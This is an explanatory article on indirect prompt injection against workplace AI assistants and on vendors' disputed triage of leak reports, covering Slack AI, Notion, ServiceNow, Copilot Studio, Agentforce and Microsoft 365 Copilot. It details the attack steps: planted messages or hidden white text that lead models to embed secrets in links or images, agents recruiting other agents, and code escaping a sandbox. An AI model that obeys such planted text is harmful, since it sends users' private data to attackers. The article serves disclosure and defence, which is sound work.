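# Slack AI and the disputes over whether prompt-injection data leaks are intended behaviour

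## How planted text makes an AI assistant leak data, and how vendors judge reports of it

Workplace AI assistants answer employees' questions from their company's own messages, documents and records. Slack, Microsoft, Notion, Salesforce and Google sell them, and related assistants work inside coding tools. These assistants also read text that outsiders can write or influence, which an attacker can use to make them send private data out of the company. Security researchers have demonstrated such leaks since 2023. Vendors have fixed many of them but have answered some reports by calling the behaviour intended. Slack said this in August 2024 about the channel search behind a leak from its assistant, Slack AI.

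### From a question to an answer

An AI assistant has to look up a company's files each time it answers, because the language model that writes the answers does not hold them. Engineers call this lookup retrieval. In April 2024, Slack described how Slack AI does it. The software fetches the relevant messages and sends them to the model in a single prompt, with instructions for handling them, such as to summarise a channel. The model keeps nothing after it writes its answer.

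Slack's main privacy promise is that, during this lookup, the software fetches messages with the permissions of the person who asked. The assistant therefore works only with data that person could already open, and only that person sees the answer. This stops people from using the assistant to read private channels they can't open, but it doesn't limit what the fetched text contains or who wrote it. An incoming email or shared document may come from someone with no access to private data, and retrieval can place it in the same prompt as a confidential file.

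Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in a message, file or web page and waits for someone else's assistant to retrieve them. Greshake and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Bing chat and on code-completion tools, and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing a stranger's text resembles running a stranger's program. The attack takes little technical skill. Microsoft (2025) points out that a plain text file can carry the instructions, and that white text on a white page hides them from a human reader.

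Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text in a form the database can never execute. Language models have no equivalent, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates commands from material to work on. In his example, a job candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

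David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. The browser company Brave expressed a similar view in June 2026, at least for models as they are now built, in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*. Microsoft's partial defences include Spotlighting, which marks outside text with delimiters, inserted characters or an encoding and tells the model not to follow instructions in it, and a classifier that looks for known forms of attack. Microsoft describes both as probabilistic, meaning that they make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out, and advises developers to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

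### How the data gets out

To steal data, an attacker needs both a successful injection and an exfiltration channel, a feature of the product that sends information somewhere the attacker can read. Brave tested two products that differ in this respect. Cotypist, an autocomplete program for the Mac, followed instructions planted in a local document and could be steered towards suggesting the user's own passwords, but it takes no actions of its own and the user has to press a key to accept a suggestion. Mozilla's Tabstack browses the web on behalf of AI agents. When Brave asked it to summarise a page containing invisible instructions, it opened a form on a site that Brave controlled, typed in the conversation history and submitted it.

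Most leaks need nothing as elaborate as a form, because a web address can carry data. Suppose that planted text tells an assistant to find a customer's renewal price and add it to the end of a link. The answer then contains an address like this one:

`attacker.example/collect?data=renewal-price-48000`

The part before the first slash identifies the server. Everything after it goes to that server as part of the request, and servers routinely record the requests they receive. Once any program opens the address, the attacker can read the price in the log, even if the server returns an error or nothing at all. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) uses a placeholder of the same form to explain the problem.

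If the assistant shows the address as an ordinary link, the user has to click it, and a vendor may fairly treat that as a lesser risk. If the assistant's answer includes an image at that address, the browser fetches the image when it displays the answer, and the data leaves without a click. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a no-click leak of this general kind in Microsoft's Copilot.

Even a plain link may leak data without a click if the assistant replies inside a messaging app. Many such apps fetch a linked page in advance to show its title and a thumbnail, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* notes that this preview sends the same type of request as a click. The security firm found that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, was exposed to this leak under its default Telegram settings. Turning off previews with a one-line configuration change stopped the leak but left the agent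 just as open to injection.

Vendors can often use ordinary engineering to reliably close a channel that leaks data, even though prompt injection itself remains unsolved. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. By his account in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a header, a short instruction to the browser that restricted image loading. OpenAI showed little interest in a fix at first and added its initial protection in December.

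By January 2026 OpenAI had a more general method. Its software opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address that the model has just built around a secret will normally fail this test, and the user then gets a warning or the agent looks for another source. OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites but found it too weak, since many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, and too strict for people who browse widely. The check protects against leaks through the address itself but does not ensure that a page is free of harmful instructions.

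Slack now lists its safeguards in a similar way, with measures against prompt injection and the filtering of web addresses as separate entries. The separation matters for the disputes over intended behaviour because a vendor can be right that nobody knows how to eliminate injection and still have left open a channel for leaking data that it could have closed quickly.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

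Newer models generally resist planted instructions better than older ones did. The most recent figures are the November 2026 results of PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

The firm started with GDPval, a collection of realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and planted malicious instructions in the material. These instructions follow patterns that PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. The firm ran all models at medium effort and reports 95% confidence intervals with k=5, which usually means five runs of each test.

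Across the 21 models in the original comparison, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. Grok 4.5 had the highest rate, at 91.4%. The rate was 10.0% (±4.2 percentage points) for Claude Fable 5.2 and 7.6% (±3.8) for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon, which was added later and is not included in the average, had the lowest rate, at 2.4% (±2.2). Newer versions can be much more resistant, as GPT-6 Astra was compared with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at 33.3%, but they aren't always. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 50.0%, did clearly worse than Kimi K3, at 31.4%.

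PromptArmor's success rates count ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems as well as data leaks, and a finished product may have link filters or approval steps that would stop some of the attacks. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, which is only roughly true, an attacker who made 29 of them would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once against a model that fails 2.4% of the time.

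### From report to verdict

A researcher who finds a leak normally sends the vendor a written report with steps to reproduce it. Some vendors pay for valid reports through a bug bounty programme, and others accept them without payment. Many hire a contractor for the first check, known as triage. HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, an account by an analyst at one such contractor, describes a team that tests each report, removes those it considers invalid or repetitive, and passes the rest to the vendor. The vendor can still change the outcome, and HackerOne's *Report States* lists a separate status for reports that have passed the contractor's check and await the vendor's review.

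GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's handbook for its own staff, shows what happens next. An engineer reviews the contractor's work and decides whether the report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate. If it is none of these, the engineer scores its severity, opens an internal ticket with a due date and marks the report "Triaged". Wording differs between programmes, but the common verdicts come to this:

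| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Triaged | The checkers have confirmed the flaw and passed it on for repair |
| Needs more information | The checkers cannot yet confirm the flaw from what the researcher sent |
| Duplicate | Someone has already reported the same flaw |
| Informative | The report may be accurate, but the vendor sees no security flaw that calls for a fix |
| Out of scope | The programme's rules exclude this product or type of flaw, whether or not it does harm |
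| Feature, or intended behaviour | The vendor designed the product to work this way |
| Known issue | The vendor acknowledges the weakness but accepts or rewards no further reports of it |

Only some of these verdicts are judgements about harm. The bounty platform HackenProof, for example, closes a report as "Not Applicable" if a request for more information goes unanswered for over 15 days, according to its *Reports Basics*. Salesforce, which owns Slack, lists five statuses in *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*: New, Needs More Information, Triaged, Closed and Duplicate. An outsider cannot tell from "Closed" alone whether the company fixed a flaw or rejected the report.

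The outcome of a prompt-injection report depends largely on whether the researcher can demonstrate a consequence. Microsoft reasonably argues that all text in a prompt exists to influence the answer, so it treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user never wanted. A report that shows only a model following planted text may therefore be rejected when one that also shows a working exfiltration channel would be accepted.

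Vendors can fix a reported leak quickly. Brave reported the Tabstack leak on 13 May 2026, Mozilla confirmed it the next day, and by 1 June Mozilla had a fix, which Brave verified itself. Brave then published its findings, after both companies whose products it had tested checked the text for accuracy.

After a fix, the vendor may publish an advisory describing the flaw and who was affected. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue that lets customers track it. According to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities decide on submissions within their own area, and an authority of last resort takes reports that no other one covers. Many software vendors are the numbering authority for their own products, so a vendor that disputes a report may also be the first to decide whether it gets a CVE.

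Cloud services can have CVEs too. In We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a podcast about the 2024 rules, CVE Program board members stressed that assignment does not depend on the type of technology, and they specifically named cloud services and AI. The current edition, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. Vendors have less practical reason to publish a CVE for a hosted assistant, though, because they can fix it for every customer at once, with nothing to install. The lack of a CVE is therefore weak evidence that there was no flaw.

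### What vendors' written rules accept

In a University of Edinburgh survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, from model developers to makers of office applications. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

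The study's figures for particular attacks come from far fewer cases. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 cases where a policy addressed it (71%). Jailbreaking, where users talk a model out of its own safety rules, was in scope in 3 of 11 (27%). One reason for the gap is that the two attacks harm different people. Google argues in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, whereas an indirect injection lets an attacker use the assistant against someone else.

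The 71% figure can easily mislead. Ten companies out of 264 is under 4%, and most of the others had written nothing on the subject. Companies that haven't addressed it in writing may still fix prompt-injection flaws. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had patched one although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

Among vendors whose policies excluded AI flaws, seven said the reported "attack" was expected behaviour from the model, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and five cited results that researchers could not reliably reproduce. GitHub wrote that it accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. But policies that described a flaw by its result almost always put it in scope. Unauthorised access to data was in scope all nine times it appeared, and flaws defined by the security goal they violate were in scope 91% of the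 time. Vendors may therefore be more likely to accept a leak reported as exposed customer data than the same leak reported as "prompt injection".

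## Slack AI in August 2024

Slack is messaging software in which a company's staff talk in channels inside a shared workspace. Every member can search and open public channels, but a private channel is open only to the people in it. Slack AI uses both kinds of channel to answer questions. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published on 20 August 2024, describes how a message in a public channel could make Slack AI leak what someone else kept in a private channel.

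### How the demonstration worked

The example involves an API key, a password-like code that lets one piece of software use another. A developer has posted the key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker has an ordinary account in the same workspace, but can't open the private channel and doesn't know the key.

The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts one message there. The message begins with the name of the service and the words "API key", so Slack's search is likely to pick it up when someone asks for that key. The rest instructs the model to answer with a false error message and a link to the attacker's website. The link's address ends in a placeholder word, which the model is told to replace with the real key.

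Later the developer asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieves the private message containing the key and the attacker's message, which the developer has never seen but has permission to read. Both go into the same prompt, and the model follows the planted instruction. The answer shows a loading error and a link that reads "click here to reauthenticate". The link's address contains the key, which is not in the visible text but would appear if the developer hovered over the link. Clicking the link sends the address to the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the key in the log.

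PromptArmor stressed that this differs from a scam message asking a colleague for a password. The attacker never contacts the developer. The model copies the secret into the link, and it may do the same for anyone else who asks a matching question.

Slack AI's answers often include numbered citations that link to the messages behind them, and Slack advises users to "lean on citations". In the demonstration, the only citation led to the developer's own private channel, so following it would have revealed the real key but not the attacker's message. That message didn't appear on the first page of search results either.

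A later investigation would probably have found little evidence. Slack does not store search answers on disk, so the answer containing the link would normally have disappeared. The attacker's message would have stayed in its channel unless the attacker deleted it, but someone would have had to think of looking there. PromptArmor pointed out that other people see a channel with one member only if they search for it, and that staff in large workspaces have more public channels than they can follow.

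A second demonstration used the same method for phishing, with no private data in the link. The attacker's public message mentioned a particular person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI for that person's messages, the answer included a "reauthenticate" link to the attacker's site. An attacker could target an executive by naming someone who reports to that executive. This time the answer cited the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that Slack AI's choice of citations was partly random.

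The two demonstrations show that the attack could work, but PromptArmor gave no success rate. The firm argued that an attacker could probably steal secrets without referring to them specifically, since the same question had brought up other messages about API keys. That is plausible, but the published example targeted one named key.

### The report and Slack's reply

PromptArmor sent Slack its report on Wednesday 14 August. Slack asked for more information on 15 August, and PromptArmor replied that day with more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. On 16 August Slack asked another question and PromptArmor answered it. Slack gave its verdict on Monday 19 August. PromptArmor published its report on 20 August. Slack patched the product that day and issued a public statement on 21 August.

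PromptArmor gave Slack only six days' notice, which is short for a vendor. It justified this by citing the severity of the leak and a change Slack had made on 14 August, which let Slack AI read files as well as messages. PromptArmor wanted customers to know about the risk so that they could turn off the relevant settings.

According to PromptArmor, Slack judged the evidence insufficient. In the part of the reply that PromptArmor quotes, which concerns the first video, Slack wrote that the information in question "has been posted to the public channel #slackaitesting2 as shown in the reference". It added that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in any public channel, whether or not they have joined it, and called this "intended behavior".

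Slack was therefore referring to searching public channels across the whole workspace when it called the behaviour intended. It did not say the same about sending private keys to an outside website, though a reader who sees only the last sentence could easily think it did.

### Whether the verdict answered the report

In the demonstration that PromptArmor published, the key was in a private channel with one member, and the citation pointed to that channel. Slack's argument would be sound if the key in the video had been in a public channel, because any member could then have read it and there would have been no private data to leak.

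The first video may have shown a different test, or Slack's reviewer may have misread it, and the published exchange doesn't show which. The reviewer could easily have mistaken the attacker's message for the source of the key, since it was in a public channel and began with the key's name. If "the reference" meant the citation in Slack AI's answer, the reviewer may also have relied on a feature that did not work consistently.

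Slack's reply also combined two objections, that the evidence was insufficient and that the product was working as designed. A researcher could answer the first with a clearer video but not the second, so it was unclear whether better evidence would have changed the outcome.

Slack was right about who may search public channels. PromptArmor did not dispute this, and described the search as desired functionality for Slack AI. But PromptArmor complained that text from a public channel could control what the assistant did with text from a private one, and Slack did not address this in the quoted reply.

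Permission checks couldn't have caught the problem, because the developer was entitled to read both the private message and the attacker's public one. Only the developer saw the answer, so Slack had kept its promise about permissions. But Slack had also promised that customer data would never leave its "trust boundary", the infrastructure it controls. It explained that principle mainly as a way to keep data from the companies that supply its models, but the link still carried the key out of Slack. The design treated anything the developer could read as safe to put in front of the model, even though a readable message could come from someone with no authority to instruct the assistant.

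Workspace-wide search made the attack easier to hide, but restricting the search would not have removed the flaw. If Slack AI had searched only the channels its user had joined, a message in the attacker's empty channel would never have reached the developer. The attacker could still have posted the same text in a busy channel that both of them used, though someone would have been more likely to notice it.

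The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, wrote that the reply indicated that Slack did "not yet understand the nature and severity of this problem". He regarded the API key as only an example. He thought the larger danger was that attackers had many opportunities to plant text in Slack that could draw all kinds of private details into trick links. The quoted reply supports his criticism, but he also called the attack "a little hard to follow", which may partly explain how a reviewer could miss the point.

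PromptArmor was kinder to Slack, praising its security team for responding promptly, showing a commitment to security and trying to understand the issue. It said the whole industry would need time to understand prompt injection. Slack did respond quickly, replying within a day to each of PromptArmor's first two messages and reaching a verdict on the next working day after the last one.

### The limits Slack stressed

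In its public statement, Slack (2024) described a scenario in which someone with an existing account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances". It did not repeat the argument about intended behaviour. Slack said it had deployed a patch and had "no evidence at this time of unauthorized access to customer data". It also said it had begun to investigate when it "became aware of the report", but did not mention that it had received a private report on 14 August and rejected it on 19 August.

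The attacker needed an account, which ruled out strangers with no access to the workspace. But people use private channels to keep information from others in the same company, and those others could still carry out the attack. The attacker could be a disgruntled employee or someone who had stolen an employee's login. PromptArmor cited past leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter as evidence that insiders were already a threat.

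The victim also had to click a link, and a careful user might have noticed the unfamiliar website in its address. But the attack still required less of the victim than Slack's word "phish" suggests. In ordinary phishing, a link leads to a false page where the victim types in a password, so the victim can still back out after opening the page. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, the link already contained the secret, and clicking it completed the theft. The link also came from the company's own assistant, in reply to a question the victim had just asked.

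With some chatbots used through Slack, link previews could leak data without a click. Developers whose apps post messages there can turn the previews off, as Willison noted in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024). The preview risk affects bots that post into conversations, but PromptArmor's demonstration against Slack AI itself required a click.

Slack's statement that it had no evidence of unauthorised access is harder to assess. The company made it one day after the report appeared, and the attack left few traces in the product. The stolen key would have gone to a server outside Slack, which only the attacker could inspect. Slack could have searched public channels for planted messages, but it did not say how it had investigated. PromptArmor also reported no real victims. In a fuller statement, quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private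 channel messages*, Slack promised to notify affected customers if it learned of any unauthorised access.

### The file-search change of 14 August

The limit Slack stressed most was that an attacker needed an account, but this applied only if the attacker planted the text in a Slack message. On the day PromptArmor reported the leak, Slack began to include most types of uploaded files in Slack AI's search answers, with exceptions such as images and spreadsheets. File search was on by default, but a workspace's owners and administrators could restrict it.

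This gave attackers outside the company a possible way in, even without a Slack account. In PromptArmor's example, an employee downloads a PDF containing an instruction hidden in white text, doesn't notice it, and uploads the file to Slack. Slack AI later retrieves the file when answering a colleague's question.

PromptArmor had not tested this route because it had finished testing before 14 August. It called the scenario "highly likely" to work and advised administrators to restrict file search until Slack had resolved the problem. The prediction is reasonable, since similar attacks had already worked on other assistants. But the file would have had to match a question well enough for retrieval to select it, and the victim would still have had to click. Slack might also have handled text from files differently.

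SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Salesforce, which owns Slack and later received reports of leaks from its own Agentforce assistants, did not answer the publication's question about the file route. This left customers unsure whether the patch covered files. It may have covered them, for instance by stopping the model from building links around private data, which would have closed the leak wherever the instruction came from.

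Slack AI's search now draws on PDFs, emails and Word documents uploaded to Slack, as well as linked documents from services such as Google Drive and SharePoint, according to Slack's *Privacy Principles*. Outsiders write many of the emails and PDFs that companies receive. Administrators can still turn off all file results, or only those from external services.

### What Slack has said about the patch

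Slack's public statements do not explain what the patch changed. In its statement of 21 August, Slack gave only the date and said that the patch addressed the reported issue. In the version it sent to ITPro, it said the patch was meant to stop attackers from exploiting the issue to trick other users into sharing sensitive data. Neither statement mentions a change to retrieval, links or citations.

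Slack's statement did not name PromptArmor, but it referred to a blog post that "a security researcher" had published on 20 August, the date of PromptArmor's report. Salesforce did not directly confirm to SC Media that the statement concerned the issue PromptArmor had reported, although the scenario Slack described closely matches PromptArmor's. SC Media dates the patch to Wednesday 21 August, when Slack announced it, whereas Slack dates it to 20 August.

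PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise and links no CVE to it. The missing CVE means little for a hosted service, but customers also had no technical description to check the fix against. Slack did not say that PromptArmor or anyone else outside the company had retested the product.

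In its current documentation, Slack still promises that AI search will never return anything that its regular search would not. The patch therefore probably changed something other than who can search public channels. If so, Slack fixed the leak without changing the behaviour it had called intended.

In *Agent design*, a guide in the same documentation, Slack now warns developers who build AI agents on its platform that integrating with AI "carries an inherent risk of prompt injection", and refers them to advice on preventing data exfiltration. Slack lists "context engineering to reduce the risk of prompt injection" among the safeguards for its own features, but does not explain what this involves.

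Some of these protections would not have helped in August 2024. According to Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025), its content safety filters analyse users' queries for attacks, including prompt injection. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the developer's query was an innocent request for a key, and the malicious instruction was in a message that Slack AI retrieved, so a filter that examined only the query would have missed it.

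The protection most relevant to the 2024 leak is what Slack describes as "special handling for AI-generated URLs to prevent phishing attacks", because the key leaked through a URL that the model had built. Slack doesn't say what this handling involves, when it began or whether the August 2024 patch introduced it.

These measures now also have to protect data from outside Slack. In June 2026, Slack (2026) said that Slackbot, its built-in assistant, can connect to other services to fetch Jira tickets, DocuSign contracts or customer records from Salesforce. Each request runs with the permissions of the person who asked, and administrators must approve each service first. Slack limited the initial release to tools that read data, and said that tools that write or delete data would need the user's confirmation for every action. These limits should prevent many unwanted changes, but the 2024 attack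 didn't need tools that write or delete data, because Slack AI only had to read two messages and write an answer.

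## Notion, ServiceNow, Salesforce and other workplace software

In December 2023, Writer.com, which sells a writing assistant to businesses, rejected a report of a data leak and then closed the leak once the report was public, as Slack later did. The assistant drew on web pages that users added as sources and on files they uploaded. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an attack in which a user adds a page containing instructions that the attacker has hidden in white text. The model then leaks the contents of the user's file through the address of an image in its answer.

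Writer.com already had a content security policy, a list of the places from which a browser may load material. But the list included every address at cloudfront.net, an Amazon hosting service open to anyone, so the attacker rented space there.

PromptArmor reported the leak on 29 November and sent a narrated video on 4 December. The next day Writer.com replied that the leak was not a security problem, because real customers' accounts could not reach any website. This was a factual claim about who was exposed, unlike Slack's later argument about how its product was designed. It would have justified dismissing the report, but PromptArmor answered the same day that paid accounts had the same flaw. It heard nothing more and published on 15 December. Four days later it learned that Writer.com no longer displayed images or clickable links, which closed both channels PromptArmor had demonstrated.

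### Notion's approval prompt

Notion makes software for shared documents and databases, and its assistant, Notion AI, can edit them. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack in which the attacker hides instructions in a CV, using white one-point type covered by a white image. A recruiter uploads the CV and asks Notion AI to update a hiring tracker, a document with notes on all the candidates. The model collects the tracker's text, attaches it to an address on the attacker's site and inserts an image with that address into the tracker.

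Notion then asks the recruiter whether to trust the outside site. Refusing is too late, because Notion AI has already saved the edit. Once the image is in the page, the recruiter's browser loads it, which sends the data to the attacker. In PromptArmor's test, the stolen text included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and diversity hiring goals.

Notion also used a language model to scan uploaded files and warn about malicious ones. PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing this scan, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the scan would have caught the CV. The firm argued that hidden text could cause the scanning model to classify a file as safe, and that an attacker could instead use a web page or a Notion page, which Notion did not appear to scan.

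PromptArmor filed its report through HackerOne on 24 December 2025 and rewrote it that day in the format HackerOne asked for. On 29 December the report was marked "Not Applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026 and blamed Notion for the decision. Notion explained to PromptArmor the same day that HackerOne's triage staff had closed the report before it reached Notion's team. Notion had a fix running by that night.

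Notion itself therefore never called the behaviour intended, and HackerOne applied that label without giving reasons PromptArmor could respond to. Notion was still responsible for choosing a process in which a contractor could close a serious report without Notion seeing it. PromptArmor's timeline lists no attempt to reach Notion directly in the nine days between the verdict and publication. A direct message might have produced the same fix without exposing customers for even a few hours.

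The fix Notion confirmed covered document edits. PromptArmor had also described a smaller leak in Notion Mail, where the drafting assistant could place the same kind of image in an email draft. Notion did not mention this leak when it confirmed the fix.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Each of its Now Assist agents has a job, such as sorting support tickets, and can pass work to other agents. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni published a test in which its researcher Aaron Costello used these handoffs to read a ticket he had no permission to open.

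Costello set up two agents that come with the product. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket and, in its description, instructed any agent reading it to first copy the description of a specific confidential ticket into the new ticket, and to find another agent to help if it couldn't do so alone.

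An administrator then asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket. ServiceNow's software looked for an agent that could carry out the planted instructions and brought in the second one. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. So the second agent could open the confidential ticket and copy its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker read them.

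The data leaked through an ordinary text field and never left the company's own ServiceNow system, so a filter on web addresses would not have caught it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the customer had set up outgoing email, to send records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Agents can recruit each other under three conditions, all of which AppOmni found in place by default. The model has to support the feature, and both available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant. The agents also have to be "discoverable", and ServiceNow gives them that status when the customer publishes them.

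ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviours behind the attack, which let agents find each other and share work, were intended. The company is not reported to have said that a junior employee should be able to read confidential tickets. It did not change the product's behaviour but, according to The Hacker News, revised its documentation to state the risks of these settings more clearly.

Costello agreed with ServiceNow that the product was working as designed, but he thought the behaviour was dangerous. He told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", and that the settings were "easy to overlook". AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it stands to gain when customers have to monitor their own settings.

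### Copilot Studio and Agentforce

Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce let companies build their own agents. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported on 15 April that the security firm Capsule Security had found very similar leaks in the two products. Both attacks began with the attacker filling in a form and ended with an email to the attacker.

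In the Microsoft case, which Capsule named ShareLeak, the attacker typed instructions into a field such as "comments" on a SharePoint form. Copilot Studio added this text to the agent's instructions, and the model treated it as part of them. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data was still sent. According to Claw Times, which summarised VentureBeat's coverage, data-loss prevention software did not block the email because it went through an authorised Outlook action.

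In the Salesforce case, PipeLeak, the attacker filled in a form for potential customers, known as leads. When an employee later asked the agent to review the new lead, the agent also fetched other leads' records and emailed them to the attacker. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send.

Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, with nothing for customers to install. It also assigned a CVE with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, which Capsule called "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. The public entry, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), appeared a week after the patch. Its one-sentence description mentions neither forms nor prompt injection, so customers could learn that Copilot Studio had exposed data but not how.

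Claw Times also reported that the patch had not fully stopped the leak. CSO Online's account does not support this. It describes the ignored warning as a finding from Capsule's research and says that Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule disclosed it. Such patches still warrant some caution. After an earlier leak from a Copilot Studio agent, researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance found that Microsoft's fix, which took under two months, seemed to consist mainly of a classifier that blocked their particular prompts. An attacker may get past such a classifier by rewording the prompt.

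Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called how the data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to have a person approve the agent's actions. When VentureBeat published the story, Salesforce had not issued a CVE or an advisory. According to Claw Times, a spokesperson said later that day that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for actions involving email.

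"Configuration-specific" was a fair description, since the leak depended on a setting, but Salesforce had chosen the default, which exposed customers who didn't change it. Salesforce had already patched ForcedLeak, another leak through lead forms, which The Hacker News (2025) covered that September. But that patch restricted web addresses, and PipeLeak sent its data by email.

### Whether to leave safety to customers' settings

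ServiceNow and Salesforce both argued that customers could have configured their agents safely. The argument has considerable merit. A company knows which of its agents need to send email or work together, and banning these actions for every customer would break many legitimate uses. Limiting what an agent can do is also more reliable than telling a model to ignore planted text. Costello himself wrote that secure configuration is as important as protections in the prompt, and sometimes more effective.

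ServiceNow's customers had the controls they needed to prevent his attack. The attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision, and administrators can require a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. They can also split agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text can't call on one that changes records. One setting overrides supervision for all of an agent's tools, but it is off by default.

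Customers can end up with a dangerous arrangement without choosing it. A ServiceNow administrator who deploys two useful agents to the same assistant also puts them on the same team, and AppOmni notes that users often don't realise this. The person making the choices may not even be an administrator. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) highlights the product's no-code interface, which lets employees who aren't programmers build agents. Many of them will know little about prompt injection.

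Capsule also objected to Salesforce's answer on the grounds that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. This is true of an agent that needs permission for every step. It is less persuasive against the change Salesforce then made, which requires confirmation only when the agent sends email, the step at which the data would leave. Confirmation helps only if the employee can see what the message contains and where it is going, and if nothing happens until the employee answers, a condition that Notion's prompt failed.

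Customers also cannot prevent some leaks by changing settings. Aim Labs (2025), which found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented it.

A vendor can reasonably hold customers responsible when the product is safe by default and the customer knowingly relaxes its settings. Salesforce moved towards that position by turning confirmation on. ServiceNow reportedly changed its documentation, which helps administrators who read it but leaves the defaults the same.

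### ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The team that discovered EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. In each case the attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the victim doesn't have to open it. The attack begins when the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.

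The data could then leave in three ways, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, sets out:

- Copilot put the data in the address of an image. When the victim's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server and passed the data on.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in its address. Microsoft's own background processing later opened the link.
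- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data straight to an outside server. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access.

The saved document was the hardest of the three for a user to notice. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in Cato's tests, Microsoft's servers sent out the data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Antipov adds that Bing had relayed data in an earlier attack, SearchLeak, though that one needed a click.

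Microsoft treated all three as vulnerabilities. Cato reported them between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the one involving saved documents on 11 November and the one involving images on 15 November. It made the changes on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Each flaw has a CVE number, but two of the three entries were still empty when Cato published. Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

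Microsoft does not call any of this behaviour intended in any of the press accounts. It would have been hard to make that claim about the sandbox, because Microsoft had promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave. Customers who read that documentation carefully would have overestimated their security.

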